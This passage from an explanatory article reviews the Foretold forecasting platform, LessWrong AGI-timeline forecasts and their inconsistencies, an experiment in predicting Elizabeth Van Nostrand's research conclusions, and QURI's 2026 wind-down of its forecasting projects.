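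The discussion had no fixed definition of AGI. Ought saw this as an advantage because the forecasts showed how differently people understood the term. One reader replied that the numbers meant little, since "AGI" could refer to a collection of systems that replaced most menial jobs with a success rate just above 50%, or to a single system that did everything any human can do at no extra cost. This is a strong objection to the aggregate, which averages dates for different events. It matters less for Perez's change of mind, which came from comparing reasons.

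### The "AGI Predictions" questions

In November 2020, a second LessWrong post used Elicit to ask yes-or-no questions, this time with AGI defined as a unified system that at least matches any human's ability at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Readers answered by clicking on a scale. Several of the aggregates, as of about the start of 2021, are listed below.

| Question in Elicit | Aggregate | Forecasts |
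|---|---|---|
| Will a single AGI or AGI project gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough to dominate the world)? | 62% | 115 |
| Will an existential catastrophe happen before AGI? | 12% | 100 |
| Will there be another "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest, before AGI? | 29% | 95 |
| Will AGI need more than three breakthroughs on the level of deep learning? | 25% | 84 |
| Will developers become unable to keep scaling up AI before AGI? | 25% | 75 |
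| Will scaling stop producing better AI before AGI? | 32% | 66 |

The last two answers add up to about 56%. If the forecasters treated the two causes as mutually exclusive, they thought it slightly more likely than not that scaling would run out before AGI.

Answers to related questions did not always fit together. The post asked for the chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe, then for the same chance given a gradual economic take-off and given a sudden one. These must satisfy

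P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | gradual) × P(gradual) + P(catastrophe | sudden) × P(sudden)

One reader's intuition for the last conditional probability was 41%, but their other three answers implied 47.6%, which they planned to enter instead. Another reader pointed out that the last answer was no more likely to be wrong than the others, and suggested adjusting all four until they agreed.

The take-off questions also contained an error. They were meant to ask when world GDP would double, but they asked when its growth rate would double, which would happen if growth rose from 0.5% to 1% a year. Because people had already answered, the organisers left the faulty questions in place and added corrected ones.

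The sharpest disagreement was over the value of research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies AI timelines, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 53%, or 93% if the existing alignment research community stopped work. Those figures imply that the community would prevent about 43% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. A reader asked why this group should be so much more likely to succeed than everyone else, since any company building a useful AI system has to make it do what people want. Kokotajlo replied that the answers had been quick and intuitive, and on reflection stood by the 93% but conceded that the 53% might be too optimistic.

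Most of these questions cannot resolve until AGI arrives, although a catastrophe or an AI winter would settle one of them early. The question of whether most AGI researchers will agree with safety concerns has a 2030 deadline. The counterfactual question about alignment researchers stopping work will probably never have a checkable answer.

### The 2020 timelines in December 2026

Two of Ought's smaller forecasts are closer to being scored. In the summer of 2020, Ought offered to spend up to an hour on any question from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader asked when OpenAI's API would reach $100 million in total revenue, assuming it ever did. Ought's median forecast was 17 April 2022. Scoring it requires a figure for API revenue that excludes ChatGPT subscriptions.

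Another reader asked when an AI would play computer games it had never seen about as well as a casual human trying them for the first time. The reader gave a 38% chance of this happening by the end of 2026, with a median around 2040. They started from a set of models that together gave 18%, then raised the estimate because GPT-3 and similar systems kept improving as they grew. The most heavily weighted model assumed that the computing power needed was equally likely to fall anywhere within about 18 further factors of ten, and that developers would cover three to five of these in the following five years. The deadline is weeks away, but someone would still have to choose a representative set of games and decide what counts as casual play.

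Nobody can yet score the AGI timelines in full, and forecasters' scores for the early years differ little. If AGI does not arrive by the end of 2026, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance of arriving by then scores −0.15 for that part of the forecast, and one who gave it 2% scores −0.03.

Newer estimates still disagree by decades. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and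 the median superforecaster said 2047.

The superforecasters' year, 2047, is also the median in Ought's 2020 discussion, but the match is partly a coincidence. Ought's participants had no fixed milestone, and their aggregate included the possibility that AGI would come after 2100 or never. If that possibility had a 20% probability, for example, assuming arrival this century would move the median to the date by which the original curve had reached 40%, which is earlier than 2047. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is a lower bar than outperforming leading professionals in every such occupation, so some of the gap between 2028 and 2047 comes from the definitions rather than different expectations about AI.

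## What the scored experiment showed and why the platform closed

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive may go unscored for decades. The Foretold experiment with Elizabeth Van Nostrand produced scores much sooner because forecasters were predicting what she would conclude, and she could then do the research.

### How the experiment worked

Van Nostrand was known for "epistemic spot checks", blog posts in which she tested a book's reliability by researching some of its claims. For the experiment she took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, David Landes's history of industrialisation in Western Europe, and added a question about the reliability of the whole book. One item was the average French worker's wage before the Industrial Revolution, as a percentage of the British wage.

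She had six hours for the eight claims she researched, and spent less time on those whose answers quickly became obvious. For each claim she entered a curve showing how confident she expected to be in it after ten more hours of research. A narrow curve around 70% meant she expected to stay about 70% confident, and a wide one meant more research could easily change her mind.

Before starting, she read a version of the forecasters' comments from which the organisers had removed all probabilities and opinions. One forecaster thought that Britain probably had the better legal climate for industry, because the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had limited the monarch's power and strengthened merchants. The version Van Nostrand read included the point about the two revolutions but not the forecaster's conclusion. Once she had settled on her answers, she could read the full comments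 and revise her answers, but she never did.

The organisers also tested whether her answers were stable. She spent three more hours on each of two randomly chosen claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and entered new answers. They found her highly consistent. This made her answers a dependable target for forecasters, although the answers could still be historically wrong.

The design drew on iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's AI safety proposal. In the amplification step, a person uses AI assistants to answer questions better than they could alone. In the distillation step, developers train a faster model to give the same answers, and the person uses that model as an assistant in the next round. The forecasters took the place of the AI. Their comments helped Van Nostrand with her research, and their forecasts could replace her research for claims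 she never examined. The organisers trained no model and ran only one round. They mainly wanted a practical way to get more research out of a few trusted people.

### How well the forecasters did

The organisers recruited 19 forecasters through a mailing list of people interested in forecasting experiments. Some were about as good as superforecasters, while others had little experience. The average of their final forecasts got a log score of about −0.5, compared with about −4 for Van Nostrand's three-minute guesses. A second group, crowdworkers from the online platform Positly, also scored about −4.

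The 19 network forecasters did better than the crowdworkers on all eight claims, and both groups found the same claims difficult. If the groups were equally good and the results on different claims were independent, the network forecasters would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing better on all eight. The 95% error ranges around the two groups' average scores overlapped for 80% to 90% of the experiment, but those ranges also reflect how much the claims varied in difficulty, which does not affect a claim-by-claim comparison.

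The gap is therefore probably real, but its cause is unclear. The organisers had not planned a comparison group and added the crowdworkers after the original experiment ended. Crowdworkers earned about $15 an hour, with a $35 bonus for the top three, and put in less effort. They did not know that Van Nostrand had chosen, and would judge, the claims. They also used only simple curves, which made large losses more likely.

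Neither comparison includes the easiest forecast, a flat line that spreads probability evenly from 0% to 100%. If Foretold's scoring rule had the form that its maximum score of 0 suggests, the flat line's score would depend only on how narrow Van Nostrand's final curve was. The figures below assume that her curve was bell-shaped.

| Standard deviation of Van Nostrand's final curve | Score of a flat forecast |
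|---|---|
| 17 percentage points | −0.5 |
| 10 percentage points | −1.3 |
| 5 percentage points | −2.3 |
| 1.5 percentage points | −4.0 |

Unless her conclusions were extremely narrow, the crowdworkers and her own first guesses did worse than a flat line, the forecast of someone who claims to know nothing. They must have been badly overconfident on at least some claims. The network forecasters may have gained much of their advantage just by being less certain. The organisers suspected this, since averaging two or three curves produces a wider one. A score of −0.5 is impressive if her final curves typically had a standard deviation of 5 points, but if the standard deviation was typically 17, a flat line would have scored the same.

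### What the forecasts cost

Getting the network forecasters' aggregate on a claim cost about 20% more than having Van Nostrand research it. The organisers based this estimate on a survey of participants, who spent about half an hour per claim on average. They counted the value of that time, including the good participants could otherwise have done with it, but not their own work running the experiment.

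To measure the benefit, they treated the average of Van Nostrand's final curve as the truth and calculated how much the forecasts improved on her first guess. Each dollar spent on the network forecasters bought about 73% as much improvement as a dollar spent on her. Since the forecasters cost 20% more in total, this implies that they provided about 87% as much improvement as her own research. The crowdworkers' forecasts were worse than her first guess by this measure.

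The organisers thought the method could be worthwhile even at these prices, because forecasters can work on many claims at once. Suppose a list has 100 claims, and having Van Nostrand research one of them costs one unit. Using all 19 forecasters on every claim would cost 120 units, and having her check eight claims at random would bring the total to 128. This would save most of her time but cost more than the 100 units needed for her to research the whole list.

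However, most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. If every forecaster cost the same, using two per claim would cost about 13 units for the whole list, or 21 including the checks. That would be good value even if accuracy fell substantially.

Two forecasters might not be enough in practice. The first person to forecast on most claims was one of the best in the group, and an organisation hiring two people could not count on finding someone as good. Later forecasters could see the current aggregate and may have stayed close to it, which would make their knowledge look less useful than it was.

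Longer lists also make the forecasters' pay less predictable. If Van Nostrand checks 8% of the claims instead of 80%, the reward per checked claim must be ten times larger to keep expected pay the same. The organisers had already doubled the payments after seeing the results because their scoring had been too harsh.

A reader on LessWrong questioned whether the forecasters were any easier to replace than Van Nostrand. If they were also generalist researchers and spent about as long on each claim, the method might not scale well. One reply was that the value of people's time matters more than how much of it they spend, and that it was useful to know that others could do her work at all. This is a fair answer when her time is unusually scarce, but the case for the method then depends on finding capable people whose time is less valuable.

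### Shared evidence and a single judge

Van Nostrand read the network forecasters' comments, so they helped choose the evidence behind the answers they were trying to predict. If several of them had cited the same misleading source, she could have made the same mistake and they would still have scored well. This influence may also have given them an advantage over the crowdworkers, who joined later. The organisers proposed repeating the experiment with questions that had known answers and an evaluator who would not see any comments.

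Relying on one evaluator also meant readers had to trust Van Nostrand's judgement. The organisers considered using several evaluators, or asking forecasters for their own views as well as their predictions of hers. Someone who disagreed with her but could predict her views accurately might know something she did not.

The payment rule discouraged cooperation. Forecasters earned bonuses for beating the aggregate, so anyone who shared a useful fact helped others improve the aggregate and reduced their own bonus. Several people wrote detailed comments anyway, perhaps because they knew Van Nostrand would read them, but they did not discuss the claims with one another. One proposed remedy was to show each comment to a random half of the forecasters and reward its author if that half did better than the other half.

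High average accuracy can also hide the failures that matter most. The organisers gave the example of a crowd that predicts a venture capitalist will reject every startup. The crowd could be right 99 times out of 100 and still miss the one investment that makes nearly all the money. The organisers also worried that some of the most important questions, including some in AI alignment, are still too unclear to express as numbers.

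The organisers called the project an "exploration" because they had tested several ideas at once and made some decisions along the way. They presented it as tentative evidence that the method could work. The project used only eight claims from one book and one judge, so it cannot support a much stronger conclusion. It also did not test whether the same forecasters could predict progress in AI.

### From the pandemic to Squiggle

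Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Foretold had about 20 questions about the disease and let anyone add more, but it had few predictions. Metaculus had fewer questions about the disease but many more predictions. Foretold also provided the forecasting infrastructure for the Epidemic Forecasting group's website, epidemicforecasting.org, according to the April 2020 issue of the *Forecasting Newsletter*. Sempere, who wrote the newsletter, declared a conflict of interest involving Foretold and Lagerros.

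Gooen left the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020 to work full time at QURI, according to QURI's *About* page, but soon turned from Foretold to other software. Gooen published programming notebooks about Foretold from October 2019 until the spring of 2020, and later ones about Squiggle, a programming language for making estimates with uncertain quantities. The first overview of Squiggle is dated 24 November 2020 on *QURI*, a LessWrong page that lists posts about the institute.

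Metaforecast, the search tool for forecasts from many sites, followed in March 2021. QURI released an early version of Squiggle in August 2022 and made it a larger part of its work, then took over Guesstimate in 2023. QURI's history of itself includes Squiggle and Guesstimate but not Foretold.

QURI reportedly stopped work on Foretold because it preferred smaller applications and research. Its next projects, Metaforecast and Squiggle, fit that explanation. The first version of Metaforecast took only a few weeks to build and used forecasts that other sites had already collected. A researcher could use Squiggle alone. Foretold, by contrast, wasn't much use until people had written questions, forecast on them and entered the answers.

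On 19 June 2026, Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that QURI would wind down Foretold and Metaforecast, both of which had stopped working. QURI would keep Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub (a site for sharing Squiggle models) and RoastMyPost running, without full-time employees. It had enough funding for at least four years of basic maintenance. Gooen invited anyone interested in reviving one of the projects to get in touch.

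Gooen attributed the change to limited budgets for computing power, concern that advanced AI might arrive soon, and an offer to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. These reasons explain why QURI stopped developing software in 2026, but not why Gooen had moved on from Foretold about six years earlier.

### Did forecasting need better software?

A likely reason appears in a recorded conversation from before the launch, in which Gooen debated the value of forecasting tools with Vaniver, a LessWrong user. Vaniver argued that prediction markets were already fairly easy to run, but that most organisations that could benefit from them had not adopted them, and that a lack of programmers was not what stopped them. An executive might ask forecasters about a decision, be told "87%" and then decide by intuition anyway. An organisation might have to change how it made decisions to make real use of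 forecasts.

Vaniver also thought that if forecasting were easy to put to use, even crude early tools should have succeeded. The Good Judgment Project's success owed more to finding good forecasters than to its software. Forecasts could also be precise but leave out what mattered. For example, the LessWrong team could predict how many posts the site would have without learning whether the site was any good.

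Gooen replied that the tools had not had a fair test. He estimated that PredictionBook had taken one or two years of engineering work and Metaculus three to five. A commercial product for companies cost about $400 a month, and he still found it messy. Some organisations already used numbers in their decisions. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, had large spreadsheets of estimates. Others made internal predictions without specialised tools, so better software could help them even if they didn't change their habits first.

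Vaniver became more optimistic about tools for effective altruist groups during the conversation. These groups were more interested in forecasting than most companies, and helping a few people spend large sums slightly better could repay the cost. Gooen said he would give up on forecasting software if he found a better tool to build, or if one or two excellent programming teams tried creative approaches and failed. Squiggle may have met the first condition.

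Foretold's history supports Vaniver's view more than Gooen's. The site could handle private groups and complicated distributions, and its forecasters did well in the Van Nostrand experiment, but there is little sign that organisations came to depend on it. However, this was a limited test of Gooen's view, because the site had a small budget and was actively developed for only a short time. Metaculus had attracted a large community without all of Foretold's features, so some people did want to use forecasting sites.

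Foretold also did not make questions easy to write. After the experiment, the organisers called the process hard and time-consuming, and said that a forecast's usefulness depended heavily on the question. Participants had to understand the scoring rule, the random selection of claims, and answers given as probability distributions. Those demands would have put off some organisations even if the software had worked perfectly.

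Other forecasting projects had similar trouble. Sage, a project linked to the forecasting group Samotsvety, built a working prototype platform, but its trial on questions relevant to important research went poorly. Sage struggled to write AI governance questions that were both relevant and resolvable, and talented forecasters had little time. Sage moved on to apps that teach forecasting skills. Ought decided that many forecasts needed better research and reasoning more than better infrastructure, and stopped focusing on its forecasting software, Ergo.

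Money may have been another obstacle, although the evidence is mostly from later years. In comments on the 2026 announcement, Gooen wrote that raising funds had been "definitely not trivial", even though QURI usually asked for much less than $1 million. The FTX Future Fund and later Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had taken an interest in the field, but both funding programmes closed fairly quickly. Most effective altruist funders had come to focus on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks. The FTX fund began in 2022, so its closure cannot explain why work on Foretold stopped around 2020, but the lack of steady funding could help explain why nobody revived it.

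Some effective altruists thought forecasting received too much money. In *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold argued that the field had not proved very useful and that the movement's funders should stop supporting it.

Gooen also explained in 2026 why he had not turned Guesstimate and Squiggle into businesses. The market was small, and reaching a larger one would probably have meant changing the products. He was more motivated to help researchers and nonprofits than to sell software to companies. Foretold served much the same small group of users, so it too would probably have had to rely on donors or become a different product.
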